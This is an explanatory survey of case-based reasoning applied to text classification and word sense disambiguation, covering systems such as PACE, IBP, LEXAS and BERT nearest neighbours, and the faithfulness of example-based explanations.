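# Case-based reasoning as an interpretable approach to text classification and word sense disambiguation

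## Case-based reasoning and what counts as an explanation

Case-based reasoning is a method in artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by retrieving similar past problems and reusing or adapting their solutions. People also reason this way, as when a physician recalls an earlier patient with the same odd combination of symptoms or a lawyer argues from precedent. Researchers have applied the method to language-processing tasks including text classification and word sense disambiguation. Part of its appeal for these tasks is that the past examples are readable text, so a system can show them to a user as the reason for its answer. However, the examples explain the answer only if the system actually used them to reach it.

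Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose a shop sorts customer messages into "billing", "delivery" and "returns", and a new message reads "You have charged my card twice for one order." A case-based system searches the messages that staff have already sorted, finds "Two payments went out for the same pair of shoes" under billing, and files the new message there.

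Word sense disambiguation means deciding which of a word's meanings applies in a given sentence. A dictionary lists at least two meanings for the noun "bank": a financial institution and the land beside a river. Given "They pulled the canoe up onto the bank", a case-based system searches sentences where someone has already marked the sense of "bank". It finds "We left the boat on the bank and walked", marked with the river sense, and chooses the same sense.

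In both tasks, a case is a stored example with its known label, either a message with its category or a sentence with the sense of one word in it. The system searches a collection of these cases, called the case base. In *CBR in Context*, Leake (1996) names two assumptions behind the method, that similar problems have similar solutions and that new problems tend to resemble earlier ones. For text, the first assumption holds only with a good measure of similarity. "The bank beside the river raised its fees" shares "beside" and "river" with many sentences about riverbanks, so a system that only counted shared words could easily pick the wrong sense.

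### The four-step cycle

In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) described the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Surveys still organise the field by this cycle.

To retrieve a past case, the system identifies the features that matter in the description of the new problem, collects plausible candidates and selects the best match. Some systems compare only surface features. Others use a model of the subject to work out why two cases match and how strongly, which requires someone to supply a large body of general knowledge.

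Reuse applies the old solution to the new problem. The system either copies the solution or adapts it, changing or reweighting what the retrieved case suggests so that it fits. Kolodner (1992), in *An Introduction to Case-Based Reasoning*, gives the example of CHEF, an early program that planned recipes. To make beef and broccoli, CHEF retrieved its recipe for chicken and snow peas and swapped the ingredients. It then deleted the boning step and lengthened the vegetable's cooking time. A category label has no parts to alter in this way. In simple classification, the system ignores the differences between the two cases and copies the label, which Aamodt and Plaza call a trivial type of reuse.

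Revision tests the proposed solution and repairs it if it fails. Somebody usually has to run the test outside the system, and the result can be slow to arrive. A hospital, for example, may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked. In the shop, a clerk revises a result by moving a misfiled message to the right category. Retention then stores the message and its confirmed category as a new case, which the system can use for the next message.

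A text classifier usually keeps retrieval and the copying form of reuse. The standard example is the nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN), in which the k most similar stored cases vote on the label. People do any revision, and researchers typically hold the case base fixed when they measure such a classifier, so it retains no new cases. By a strict standard, this hardly counts as case-based reasoning. Aamodt and Plaza expect a typical case to have some internal structure and a typical system to adapt what it retrieves, and they call bare classification by stored examples "exemplar-based" or "instance-based" reasoning. But they also use "case-based reasoning" as the generic term for the whole family. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, use the term just as broadly. They describe the simplest kind of system as one that retrieves the most similar cases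 and either adapts them or uses them directly.

Like text classifiers, many case-based systems in other fields dropped adaptation, according to Leake, and became "retrieve and propose" systems that leave it to a human user. Adaptation was hard to build because it normally uses rules, and writing those rules requires a theory of the subject. Developers had often turned to cases precisely because they had no such theory.

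Classification is also an established part of the older literature, as the "interpretive" style of case-based reasoning, which Kolodner distinguishes from the "problem-solving" style of CHEF. An interpretive reasoner judges a new situation by comparing and contrasting it with situations already classified. Leake's example is a tax lawyer seeking a home-office deduction for a client. The lawyer cites similar cases in which the deduction succeeded and argues that these resemble the client's situation more closely than the cases in which it failed. A kNN classifier does a cruder version of this, counting the votes on each side without explaining why the cases on the losing side are less relevant.

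### Origins in research on memory

The approach grew out of Roger Schank's work on human memory at Yale University. Schank's theory of dynamic memory, published in 1982, gave a central role to remindings, in which a present situation calls up an earlier one. Janet Kolodner, a member of Schank's group, used the theory to build CYRUS, which Aamodt and Plaza regard as the first case-based reasoner. CYRUS answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Its memory grouped episodes with common features under a "generalized episode" and indexed each episode by the features that distinguished it from the others. A second line of work, closer to classification, came from Bruce Porter's group at the University of Texas. Their system, PROTOS, was based on Wittgenstein's observation that everyday concepts such as "bird" or "chair" have no set of necessary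 and sufficient features. PROTOS therefore represented a category by its instances and ranked them by how typical they were.

### Deciding by cases and explaining by cases

An early argument for case-based reasoning was that it could explain its decisions. Leake argued in 1996 that neural networks could not do this, and that rule-based systems could only point to rules that a user might not understand or accept. A case-based system, in his view, could give compelling support for its conclusion by showing the user the actual past cases behind it. This argument assumes that the cases shown are the ones that produced the conclusion. That is true of the shop's message sorter, because it had nothing else to base its conclusion on.

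Researchers soon applied the idea to systems that do not retrieve cases to make their predictions. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, quote Leake's argument and apply it to predictors whose workings a user cannot inspect, such as a neural network that estimates a drinker's blood alcohol. After the network makes a prediction, their procedure creates many artificial variants of the query by altering one feature at a time, and obtains the network's prediction for each. It fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the query, to estimate how strongly each feature affects the prediction in that neighbourhood. It then uses those strengths as weights to find the nearest real case in the network's training data, and shows that case to the user.

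Keane and Kenny call such an arrangement a twin-system. A neural network and a case-based system run side by side on the same dataset, and the case-based system explains the network's predictions. To retrieve cases, it uses a description of what the network has learned, usually a set of feature weights. Keane and Kenny contrast twins with pipelines, in which a network computes features or weights that the case-based system then uses to make the prediction. The two are easy to confuse because both contain a network, a case base and a nearest-neighbour search. Of the 90 papers on hybrid systems that Keane and Kenny read in full, 34 described true twins, covering only 21 different systems. Most of the others described pipelines.

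The cases that a text classifier displays may have determined its answer, or they may only explain it. In a pipeline, a neural network turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers used to compute similarity, and a vote among the most similar stored messages determines the category. In other systems, the network's own output layer picks the category, and a separate search then finds similar messages to display as an explanation. A user might see the same screen in both situations.

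There is a simple way to tell them apart. Delete the displayed message from the case base and run the new message through again. In the pipeline the vote has changed, and if it was close the label may change with it. In the twin the trained network gives exactly the same label as before, and only the display differs. (The deleted message did help to train the network, so it had some influence long ago. Estimating that kind of influence is a separate technique, the influence function.)

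The terms used in the literature do not reflect this difference well. "Example-based explanation" covers any explanation that shows training examples related to the input, whether or not they were used to make the decision. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) does make the distinction. It sets case-based reasoning aside and surveys "case-based explanations", which use case-based methods to explain some other system. *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning* (Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon, 2025) instead separates "CBR-based" explanations, which present similar past cases to justify a decision, from "CBR-driven" explanations, which use case-based techniques to structure and communicate the reasoning. Neither term specifies what produced the decision. Help-desk systems, which were already common when Aamodt and Plaza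 wrote, retrieve old cases for a person to read, without making any decision themselves.

### Faithfulness, similarity and usefulness

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the classifier has made its prediction. The twin's display is post-hoc, as are most uses of feature attribution, which scores how much each word or other input feature contributed to a prediction. For the message about the double charge, a feature attribution method such as LIME might give high scores to "charged" and "twice" and display the scores as a heat map over the sentence.

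Such an explanation may lack faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is convincing but wrong about how the model reached it. Keane and Kenny draw on a related, older distinction between transparency, which concerns how a system reached its answer, and justification, which concerns why the answer is a good one. A similar past message can justify a label without having played any part in producing it.

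The design of a case-based system does not guarantee that its explanations are more faithful than a twin's. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that claims of "inherent interpretability" need checking. They point to attention, a component of neural networks that researchers had taken to be interpretable by design until later tests cast doubt on it. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs the same scrutiny. If fifteen stored messages vote and the screen shows only one, the display is accurate but omits fourteen votes, some of them perhaps for another category. If the similarities came from embeddings, it also omits what made those fifteen messages the nearest. Faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, because any explanation simplifies and so loses some information.

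A twin can be more or less faithful as well. When an explanation can make decisions itself, researchers can measure how often they match the original model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss this measure as "fidelity", though some authors use that word for faithfulness in general. For a twin, researchers can let the retrieved cases vote and compare the result with the network's label. Frequent disagreement would be strong evidence against the twin's faithfulness, but frequent agreement proves little, because two classifiers can label an easy message correctly for different reasons.

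Even when an example was used in the decision, a person may not see why the system treated it as similar. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round, where the viewer assumes that the colour matters but the model responds to the shape. Nugent and Cunningham attribute the problem to the similarity measure, which can contain much expert knowledge that a novice lacks. They also describe David McSherry's objection that some features of a retrieved case may count against the predicted label, so a user who sees only the case may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

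One proposed remedy is to show a case that lies between the query and the boundary with the other class. Doyle and colleagues, whose work Nugent and Cunningham also report, argued that the nearest case is not always the best one to show and that a case nearer the boundary convinces people better. It may, but if the decision was based on the nearest case, showing a different one makes the explanation somewhat less faithful to the process. A more direct remedy is to explain the similarity itself, though for a long time there was little evidence on this. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, categorised sixteen projects that explained case-based systems and found only one method for explaining similarity that anyone had tested on people, with two experts as the testers.

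Finding out whether seeing the example helps anyone requires experiments on people. One common measure is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the classifier's output, usually given an explanation. In the version that Jacovi and Goldberg attribute to Doshi-Velez and Kim, participants see the input and the explanation and guess the model's decision without access to the model. (Some authors, including Keane and Kenny, use "simulatability" more loosely as another word for transparency.) Other studies measure whether the system helps people make better decisions themselves.

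Good results on that last measure do not show that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with a hypothetical heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the heat map reveals nothing about how the model works. Similarly, a display that showed a close match beside correct labels and an irrelevant message beside wrong ones would be useful but unfaithful. Conversely, a system can faithfully show the fifteen messages that determined its vote, but a reader who cannot tell what they have in common will be no better at predicting how the system will label the next message.

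## Classifying documents by their most similar predecessors

A case-based text classifier converts a new text into numbers, measures its similarity to every stored case, and chooses a label by a vote among the nearest cases. The vote is simple arithmetic. Most of the design work goes into the numerical representation and the similarity measure, and most of the method's failures start there too.

### From words to a similarity score

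The usual conversion, called a "bag of words", ignores word order. The program lists every word in the case base and counts how often each one occurs in a text, which turns the text into a long row of numbers, nearly all of them zero. If the cases also have named attributes, such as the customer's country or the product ordered, the program can add these to the row or compare them separately, for instance by counting how many match.

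Cosine similarity compares two such rows. Write qᵢ for the value of word i in the new text q, and cᵢ for its value in a stored case c:

similarity(q, c) = Σ qᵢcᵢ / (√Σ qᵢ² × √Σ cᵢ²)

The numerator grows with every word the two texts share. The denominator corrects for length, so a message does not score highly just because it is long. With word counts, the score runs from 0, when the texts have no word in common, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions.

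Comparing the shop's messages by shared words can put a complaint in the wrong category. "You have charged my card twice for one order" contains nine different words. The stored billing message "Two payments went out for the same pair of shoes" contains ten, and the two share only "for", which gives a similarity of 1/√(9 × 10), or about 0.11. If the case base also holds the delivery message "My order came without the gift card I paid for", that message scores 0.42, because it also has ten words but shares four of them. A sorter that relied on word counts and a single neighbour would then file the double charge under delivery.

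The standard improvement is to weight the words. A common scheme multiplies each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of cases and n is the number that contain the word. A word found in every case gets log 1, which is zero. Weighting does not help here, because without "for" the billing message drops to a similarity of 0, while the delivery message still shares "order" and "card". The method does not measure the relation between "charged" and "payments". The survey *Textual case-based reasoning* (Weber, Ashley and Brüninghaus, 2006) describes FAQ-Finder, a question-answering system from 1997 that dealt with this problem by adding a measure of word similarity taken from WordNet, a dictionary organised as a hierarchy of concepts. This improved its performance. Newer systems mostly use neural embeddings for the same purpose.

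### The vote

In the simplest vote each of the k nearest cases counts once. A similarity-weighted vote gives closer cases more say. The score of a label y is

score(y) = Σ similarity(q, c), summed over those of the k nearest cases c that have label y

and the label with the highest score wins. Suppose k = 3 and the shop wants to separate complaints from enquiries. The closest stored message is a complaint with similarity 0.9, and the next two are enquiries with 0.7 and 0.6. Enquiry wins by 1.3 to 0.9.

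If the screen shows only the closest message, the user sees a complaint given as the reason for classifying the new message as an enquiry. Showing only the closest enquiry would hide the fact that a complaint was closer. An accurate display shows all three messages with their similarities, so the user can also see that the vote was fairly close. The number of messages in each class is not enough to explain the result, because each vote is weighted by similarity. If the complaint had a similarity of 0.95 and the two enquiries had 0.5 and 0.4, the complaint would win by 0.95 to 0.9.

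### News stories and census answers

Comparing a text with every stored case was slow on the computers of the 1980s. In 1986 Stanfill and Waltz introduced "memory-based reasoning", a family of nearest-neighbour methods with statistical weights on the features. It suited the massively parallel computers then appearing, which could compare thousands of cases at once. *Classifying News Stories using Memory Based Reasoning* (Masand, Linoff and Waltz, 1992) applied it to press releases on the Dow Jones news wire. The case base held about 50,000 stories that editors had already labelled from a list of about 350 codes. The system gave new stories about 80% of their correct codes (recall), and about 70% of the codes it gave were correct (precision). It took about two seconds per story, and nobody had to write definitions of the topics.

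For the 1990 census, the US Census Bureau had to sort written answers about people's work, from an estimated 22 million returns, into 232 industries and 504 occupations. Doing this entirely by hand would have cost about $15 million. *Trading MIPS and Memory for Knowledge Engineering* (Creecy, Masand and colleagues, 1992) describes PACE, a memory-based system built for this task. Its case base held 132,247 returns from the 1980 census that clerks had coded three times and experts had reviewed.

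PACE gives a word more weight the more its occurrences are concentrated in a few categories. It squares the share of the word's occurrences that falls in each category and adds up the squares. A word spread evenly over ten categories gets 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, a word split evenly between two gets 0.5, and a word that occurs in only one gets 1. Using a single weight for all categories can lose information. In the census data, "weaver" belongs to the cloth-weaving category 84% of the time and otherwise to basket, wire and metal weaving, so its weight is 0.71 whichever kind of weaver the stored case describes. An alternative version therefore gives the word a separate weight in each category, so that a match with a stored cloth weaver counts for 0.84 and a match with any other kind counts for 0.07 or less.

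Some patterns in the data would have surprised a person writing rules. "Attorneys" indicated the legal services industry 98% of the time, but "attorney" only 68%, so reducing both to a common stem would have discarded useful evidence. Pairs of words could be far more informative than either word alone. The chance that a person worked in general machinery was 24% if the industry answer contained "shop" and 29% if the occupation answer contained "machinist", but 93% if both were present.

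The weights of the matching words can be combined in different ways. Adding them favours long cases with many weak matches, while taking only the largest ignores all the other matches. For industries, the best results came from a formula between the two, 1 − Π(1 − w), which multiplies together the chances that each matching word is misleading and subtracts the product from 1. A case with one matching word of weight 0.9 scores 0.9, and a case with three matching words of weight 0.35 scores about 0.73, although simple addition would have ranked the second case higher (1.05). Using only the largest weight saves memory, because the program can store a list of words and weights for each category and discard the original returns, but the system then has no past cases to show users.

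For occupations, the best version added up the weights of single words and let the 12 nearest returns vote. The project illustrated the need for a vote with a return from an apprentice painter. The first match, "Apprentice Carpenter Painter", belonged to the wrong category, carpenter apprentices. "Apprentice Painter", with the same match score of 45, belonged to construction painters. Among the 15 nearest returns, construction painters had seven cases and a combined score of 261, and no other category scored above 72, so the vote chose the correct category. Eight of the 15 gave the occupation simply as "Painter", and the coders had put six of these under construction painters, one under supervisors and one under paint spraying.

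PACE referred a return to a clerk when its confidence fell below a threshold for the winning category. It computed confidence as A/(A + B), where A is the score of the winning category and B that of the runner-up. The painter's return gets 0.78, and the vote of 1.3 to 0.9 in the shop gets 0.59. Creecy and colleagues set the thresholds so that PACE was as accurate as human coders on the returns it coded itself, about 90% for industries and 86% for occupations. At that accuracy, it could handle 63% of the industry answers and 57% of the occupation answers. The expert system that the Bureau used in 1990 handled 57% and 37%, and took 192 person-months to build, compared with four for PACE. Neither build time includes the labour of coding the 132,247 returns, which both systems needed. Doubling the case base added three or four percentage points of accuracy, with no sign of levelling off at the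 full size.

### When similar words mislead

Census answers suit this method because they are a few words long, deal with one subject, and resemble answers that a very large number of people have already given. Other texts can share a topic and nearly all their words but need opposite labels. *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases* (Brüninghaus and Ashley, 1999) gives the sentence "No other manufacturer offered the product", which supports a claim that the product was unique. "Another manufacturer offered the product" undermines that claim. Many text classifiers first delete very common words, including "no", "other", "another" and "the", which leaves the two sentences identical, with a cosine similarity of 1.

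Length causes a different problem. If a court opinion contains 1,000 different words, each used once, and ten of them perfectly match a ten-word query, the similarity is only 10/√(10 × 1000), or 0.1. A short text that shares a couple of incidental words with the query can score higher. Larkey, who classified US patents with a combination of nearest-neighbour and Bayesian classifiers, found that it mattered how the system represented the structure of such long documents, which a bag of words ignores.

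Users also have trouble seeing why the program judged two texts similar. With plain word counts, the screen could list each word's exact contribution to the score. For example, "my", "order", "card" and "for" each contribute a quarter of the 0.42 similarity between the double charge and the missing gift card. With learned weights, such a list is much less informative. The 0.71 weight for "weaver" summarises the labels of all the stored returns that contain the word, so the one return on the screen doesn't explain it. There are also a great many weights, since about 65,000 census returns produce over 4.5 million features once the system counts pairs of words.

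One response was to build cases from something richer than single words. In the early 1990s Ellen Riloff classified texts using information extraction, in which a program first pulls specific facts out of each text. She obtained consistently high precision.

Spasic, Ananiadou and Tsujii (2005) built MaSTerClass, a system that classifies biomedical terms and keeps the order and grammar of the sentence. It decides whether an unfamiliar term names, for example, a hormone, an enzyme or a receptor. Each case is one occurrence of a known term in a sentence, together with the term's class or classes. The sentences came from 2,072 abstracts about nuclear receptors, and the classes were 13 functional types of chemical from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. About 18,000 labelled occurrences served as training cases.

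Given a new term, MaSTerClass first retrieves sentences that contain similar terms and verbs to those around it, in roughly the same number. It then compares each sentence with the new term's sentence by finding the lowest-weight set of phrase deletions, insertions and replacements that turns one into the other. Deleting a technical term has the highest weight. Replacing one term with another has a lower weight if UMLS places the two in nearby classes. The chosen set of changes also aligns the two sentences phrase by phrase. In an example from Spasic and colleagues, one sentence reports that 5 alpha-dihydrotestosterone inhibited binding to the androgen receptor, and another reports that testosterone inhibits binding to "AR". The unknown term, 5 alpha-dihydrotestosterone, aligns with testosterone, a hormone, and so gets one vote for "hormone".

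This alignment explains the similarity better than a list of shared words, because a biologist can check each pairing. It accounts for only one vote, though, and in the reported experiments every retrieved sentence at or below the average distance could vote. The system proposed every class with at least 90% of the leading class's votes. A term with ten votes for hormone and nine for pharmacologic substance would get both labels, which is reasonable because many hormones are also drugs.

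### From court opinions to legal factors

Legal researchers went further and, instead of comparing the texts directly, compared cases as lawyers tend to, by typical patterns of fact that strengthen or weaken one side's claim. The field calls these patterns factors. CATO, a program that taught law students to argue from precedent, used 26 factors to describe about 150 trade secret disputes. The factor "unique product", for example, favours the plaintiff because it suggests that competitors did not have the information. Two disputes that share factors are similar for a reason a lawyer would recognise, even if the opinions share few words.

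However, someone must first find the factors in the text, and opinions in this field usually run from two to twenty pages. Brüninghaus and Ashley first tried standard learning algorithms on whole opinions, treated as bags of words. For most factors, the algorithms could not reliably distinguish opinions where the factor applied from those where it did not. Their next program, SMILE, learned from single sentences instead. A person marked the sentences in short case summaries that showed each factor, usually 50 to 100 per factor out of about 2,200 sentences, and these served as positive examples. A decision-tree algorithm then learned which combinations of words signal the factor. SMILE assigns the factor to a new case if the tree classifies at least one sentence in the case's summary as positive.

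Sentences worked better than whole documents, and a legal thesaurus that grouped synonyms helped with some factors but not others. Later versions replaced names with roles such as "plaintiff" and added features for who did what to whom, including negation. Weber and colleagues report that both changes worked significantly better than the bag of words.

A second program, IBP (Issue-Based Prediction), uses the factors to predict who will win. It divides the dispute into issues. The plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret, meaning that it was valuable and the owner kept it secret. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant misappropriated it, either by improper means or by using it in breach of a confidential relationship. Bench-Capon (2017), in *HYPO's Legacy*, sets out which factors bear on which issue. *Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, a guide to an open-source version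 of the program, gives the rules for deciding each issue.

In one of CATO's cases, a restaurant owner named Mason sued the Jack Daniel's distillery over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Three factors favour Mason: the drink was unique, Mason had taken security measures, and the distillery's representative knew that the recipe was confidential. Two favour the distillery: Mason disclosed part of the recipe in negotiations, and experts thought that others could easily duplicate the drink. The security measures are the only factor relevant to secrecy, so IBP decides that issue for Mason without consulting any precedent. No factor concerns whether the distillery used the recipe, so IBP applies the default, which favours the plaintiff. The factors conflict on whether the recipe was valuable (unique, yet easy to copy) and on whether there was a confidential relationship (known to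 be confidential, yet disclosed in negotiations), so IBP consults past cases on these two issues.

IBP looks for precedents that share the conflicting factors. If the same side won all of them, it predicts that side. If the results are split, it tries to explain away the exceptions using "knock-out" factors, which are strong enough to account for a result largely by themselves. For instance, an owner who disclosed the secret in a public forum may have lost for that reason alone. In the open-source version, a single victory for a defendant that the program cannot explain away decides the issue for the defendant, however many plaintiffs won. In a nearest-neighbour vote, the majority would outweigh that one case.

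If no precedent shares all the factors, IBP drops one of the plaintiff's factors at a time and searches again. A case that a plaintiff won with fewer favourable factors is a good precedent for a case with more. If the results of every such search favour the plaintiff, IBP predicts that the plaintiff will win on that issue. Otherwise, it abstains on the issue.

The explanation follows the same steps. *Computer Models for Legal Prediction* (Ashley and Brüninghaus, 2006) describes how it goes through the issues, lists the past cases that contradict the prediction, and gives reasons why they should not count.

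When tested on predicting each of 186 cases from the others, IBP got 170 right and 15 wrong and abstained once, an accuracy of 91.4%. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, got 161 right. HYPO, CATO's forerunner, was right 93% of the time when it gave an answer but abstained in 50 cases. When Brüninghaus and Ashley introduced IBP in 2003, they also found that the model of legal issues and the comparison with precedents each contributed to its accuracy.

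All these figures are for cases in which human experts had already identified the factors. Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009) combined the two programs in *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, so that SMILE extracted the factors from a written summary and IBP predicted the outcome from them. According to Bench-Capon, the combination's accuracy was much closer to 70%, because finding the factors in a text is much harder than reasoning with them. This is true even of short summaries, which are far easier to process than full opinions.

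The errors also affect the explanation. If SMILE misses a negation and wrongly reports that a product was unique, IBP will build an orderly argument that cites real precedents but relies on a false fact. The argument would still be a faithful account of how IBP reached its prediction, so a lawyer could catch the mistake only by checking the sentence from which SMILE took the factor.

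## Disambiguating a word from labelled uses of it

A sentence with one word's sense labelled works as a precedent, though a much simpler one than a court opinion. It concerns only one word, the possible labels are the senses in that word's dictionary entry, and the system usually needs to search only earlier uses of the same word.

The hard part is describing the context so that the right clues count. *Domain-Specific Knowledge Acquisition for Conceptual Sentence Analysis* (Cardie, 1994) gives two sentences from business news. In one, Suzuki will produce 240,000 passenger and commercial vehicles a year at a new factory. In the other, eight industries have emerged as "vehicles" to transform Indonesia. "Vehicles" is a plural noun in both, so grammar alone does not separate the senses. A person notices "produce", "commercial" and "factory" in the first sentence.

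### Borrowing a sense from similar contexts

*A Case-Based Approach to Knowledge Acquisition for Domain-Specific Sentence Analysis* (Cardie, 1993) presents an early system that gets its description of the context from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The paper applies the system to news about joint ventures between companies. Each case describes one occurrence of a word by 39 features. Six concern the word itself, including its part of speech and its sense. Twenty describe the two words before it and the two after it, and thirteen record what the parser has found so far, such as the sense of the subject. For example, in a training sentence that begins "Toyota Motor Corp. has set up a joint venture firm", the features for "venture" record that it modifies a noun, that the next word denotes a business and that the subject is a company name.

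A person supplied the labels through a menu while the parser worked through 120 sentences, which produced 2,056 cases. Cardie drew up 14 general and 42 specific senses to suit the subject, such as "party involved in a tie-up", rather than taking them from a dictionary.

To label a new occurrence, the program counts how many features match each stored case, giving half credit when a feature is empty in both, and keeps the ten best matches. If any of the ten contain the same word, only those vote on the sense. Otherwise all ten vote, so the program can assign a sense to a word it has never seen. In Cardie's example, "this is Toyo's and JAL's third hotel joint venture", if the case base has no "Toyo's", the ten cases will be of other words in similar contexts, ideally other company names. Those cases are reasonable evidence, but a user who asked about one word might be puzzled to see ten sentences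 about others.

A plain count gives every feature equal weight. Cardie therefore used a decision-tree algorithm to find which features helped predict each unknown property of the word, and ran a separate retrieval for each property using only those features. The ten cases that determine a word's part of speech may differ from the ten that determine its sense.

The program chose the correct general sense 78.0% of the time and the correct specific sense 80.4% of the time. Always choosing the most common value would have scored 25.6% and 58.1%. However, the program had correct labels for all the surrounding words in this test. When it started with only 129 function words, such as prepositions, the scores fell to 65.3% and 74.0%.

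### A single sentence as the reason

Ng and Lee (1996), in *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources to Disambiguate Word Sense*, applied the method to ordinary dictionary senses. Their program, LEXAS, builds a separate classifier for each word and gives the word the sense it has in the closest training sentence. For the noun "interest", LEXAS describes each sentence by the parts of speech of the three words on each side, whether the noun is singular or plural, which of a set of keywords the sentence contains, the phrases immediately around the noun, and the verb that takes it as an object.

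The distance between two sentences is the sum of the distances between their feature values, which LEXAS computes with a formula adapted from Stanfill and Waltz's memory-based reasoning. For two values v₁ and v₂ of the same feature,

d(v₁, v₂) = Σ |P(sense i | v₁) − P(sense i | v₂)|, summed over all senses i

where P(sense i | v₁) is the share of training sentences with value v₁ in which the word has sense i. Suppose "interest" always means money paid on a loan after the word "accrued", and means this 90% of the time after "earned", with the other 10% meaning a share in a business. The distance between "accrued" and "earned" is then 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2. If "interest" never has either of these meanings after "national", the distance from "accrued" to "national" is 2, the maximum. Two values count as close when they predict the same senses, whatever they mean themselves. As with the census weights,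 the retrieved sentence alone does not reveal this.

On 2,369 sentences containing "interest", labelled with six senses, LEXAS averaged 87.4% accuracy over 100 random splits into training and test sentences. The best earlier result was 78%. The most common sense accounted for 53% of the sentences. When Ng and Lee tested each kind of feature alone, accuracy was 80.2% for the phrases around the noun, 77.2% for parts of speech and word form, 62.0% for keywords and 43.5% for the verb. Word order explains much of the phrases' advantage. In the phrase "in the interest of", the noun always means advantage or favour, but "in", "the" and "of" are useless as separate keywords because they occur with every sense.

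A larger test covered 191 very common and ambiguous words, averaging 7.8 senses per noun and 12.0 per verb in WordNet. LEXAS scored 54.0% on mixed texts from the Brown corpus and 68.6% on the *Wall Street Journal*. Choosing each word's most frequent sense in the training data scored 47.1% and 63.7%, so using precedents added only five to seven points.

Part of the problem was the labelling of the precedents. Ng and Lee estimated that 10–20% of their labels were wrong. WordNet's own linguists had separately labelled 5,317 of the same occurrences for a collection called SemCor, and the two sets of labels agreed on only about 57% of them. When senses are this finely divided, a displayed precedent may reflect only one annotator's opinion.

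In LEXAS, a single sentence fully determined each answer, barring ties. This was an advantage, but it made the system somewhat less accurate. *Exemplar-Based Word Sense Disambiguation*, Ng's follow-up on the same corpus, used only the phrases around the word and varied k, the number of most similar sentences whose labels are counted. Accuracy on the two test sets rose from 55.0% and 70.2% with one sentence to 58.5% and 74.5% with twenty. Choosing the best k for each word by testing on held-out training data gave 58.7% and 75.2%, slightly better than Naive Bayes.

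For some words, however, the best k was very large. As k approaches the size of the case base, the vote becomes a count of all the labels, and the system chooses the most frequent sense. Ng found 13 words for which the best k did worse than always choosing the most frequent sense, and for 11 of them the best k was at least 85. Eighty-five sentences are too many to read as an explanation, and for these words they would mostly show that one sense is common.

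### Keeping every example

Research groups in Antwerp and Tilburg developed a related approach called memory-based learning. Daelemans and van den Bosch (2009), in *Memory-Based Learning*, list case-based reasoning as another name for the same principle. They give a linguistic argument for storing every example. Rules, decision trees and trained neural networks keep an abstraction and discard the data, but in language, rare or atypical examples are often an essential part of what a system has to learn rather than noise. An idiom that occurs twice in the training text may still be the best precedent for its third occurrence.

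The TiMBL software can weight each feature by its information gain, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. For a word with two equally common senses, a feature that always reveals the sense gets a weight of 1, and one unrelated to the sense gets 0. In TiMBL, k is the number of nearest distances to include rather than the number of sentences, so if thirty stored sentences tie for closest, all thirty vote even when k is 1.

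The groups trained a "word expert" for each combination of a word and a part of speech. In *Memory-Based Word Sense Disambiguation* (Veenstra, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2000), each expert assigned the sense of the closest stored example. *Dutch Word Sense Disambiguation* (Hendrickx, van den Bosch and colleagues) applied the design to Dutch. *Evaluating the results of a memory-based word-expert approach* (Hoste, Daelemans and colleagues) gives the fullest error analysis. Its experts were trained on SemCor and tested on 2,473 words in three complete articles. Each expert could use the three words on either side, keywords from the surrounding sentences, or a combination, and used whichever source or voting scheme worked best for its word in tests on the training data.

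The system scored 64.4% overall. On the words that had their own expert, accuracy was 73.8% in tests on SemCor but 55.3% on the new articles. Hoste and colleagues suggest that missing senses may explain the drop. The words with experts averaged 4.8 senses in the training text and 7.4 in WordNet. For 603 of the 2,473 test words, or 24%, the correct sense did not occur in the training data, so a system that could only copy labels from its cases could not have scored above about 76%.

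Another 556 test words had several senses but fewer than ten training examples, so the system gave them their most frequent sense in WordNet and had no precedent to show for the answer. Verbs were the hardest. The system scored 48.6% on them and 74.6% on nouns, although the verbs with experts had more training sentences on average (87 against 53). But those verbs also had more senses, with uses spread more evenly among them.

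### Nearest neighbours among BERT vectors

All these systems depended on features that researchers had chosen. Neural language models made that unnecessary, because they compute a different embedding, or list of numbers, for a word each time it occurs, depending on the rest of the sentence. The "bank" of a river gets a different embedding from the "bank" that raises its fees. In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) tested whether a simple nearest-neighbour vote over such embeddings could identify a word's sense. They chose this classifier partly because it lets a person inspect the training sentences behind each decision.

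The procedure first reduces every word to its dictionary form, so that "danced" and "dancing" both count as "dance". It then runs each labelled sentence through BERT, a language model from Google, and stores the numbers that BERT's last four layers compute for the ambiguous word. If BERT splits the word into pieces, the procedure averages the numbers for those pieces. A new sentence goes through the same steps. The procedure then measures the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, between the new use and every stored use of the same dictionary form. It chooses the most common sense among the nearest stored uses, counting each use equally.

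Because a few senses account for most uses of a word, an ordinary vote would favour them unfairly. Wiedemann and colleagues therefore limit the number of voters to

k′ = min(k, number of examples of the word's rarest sense)

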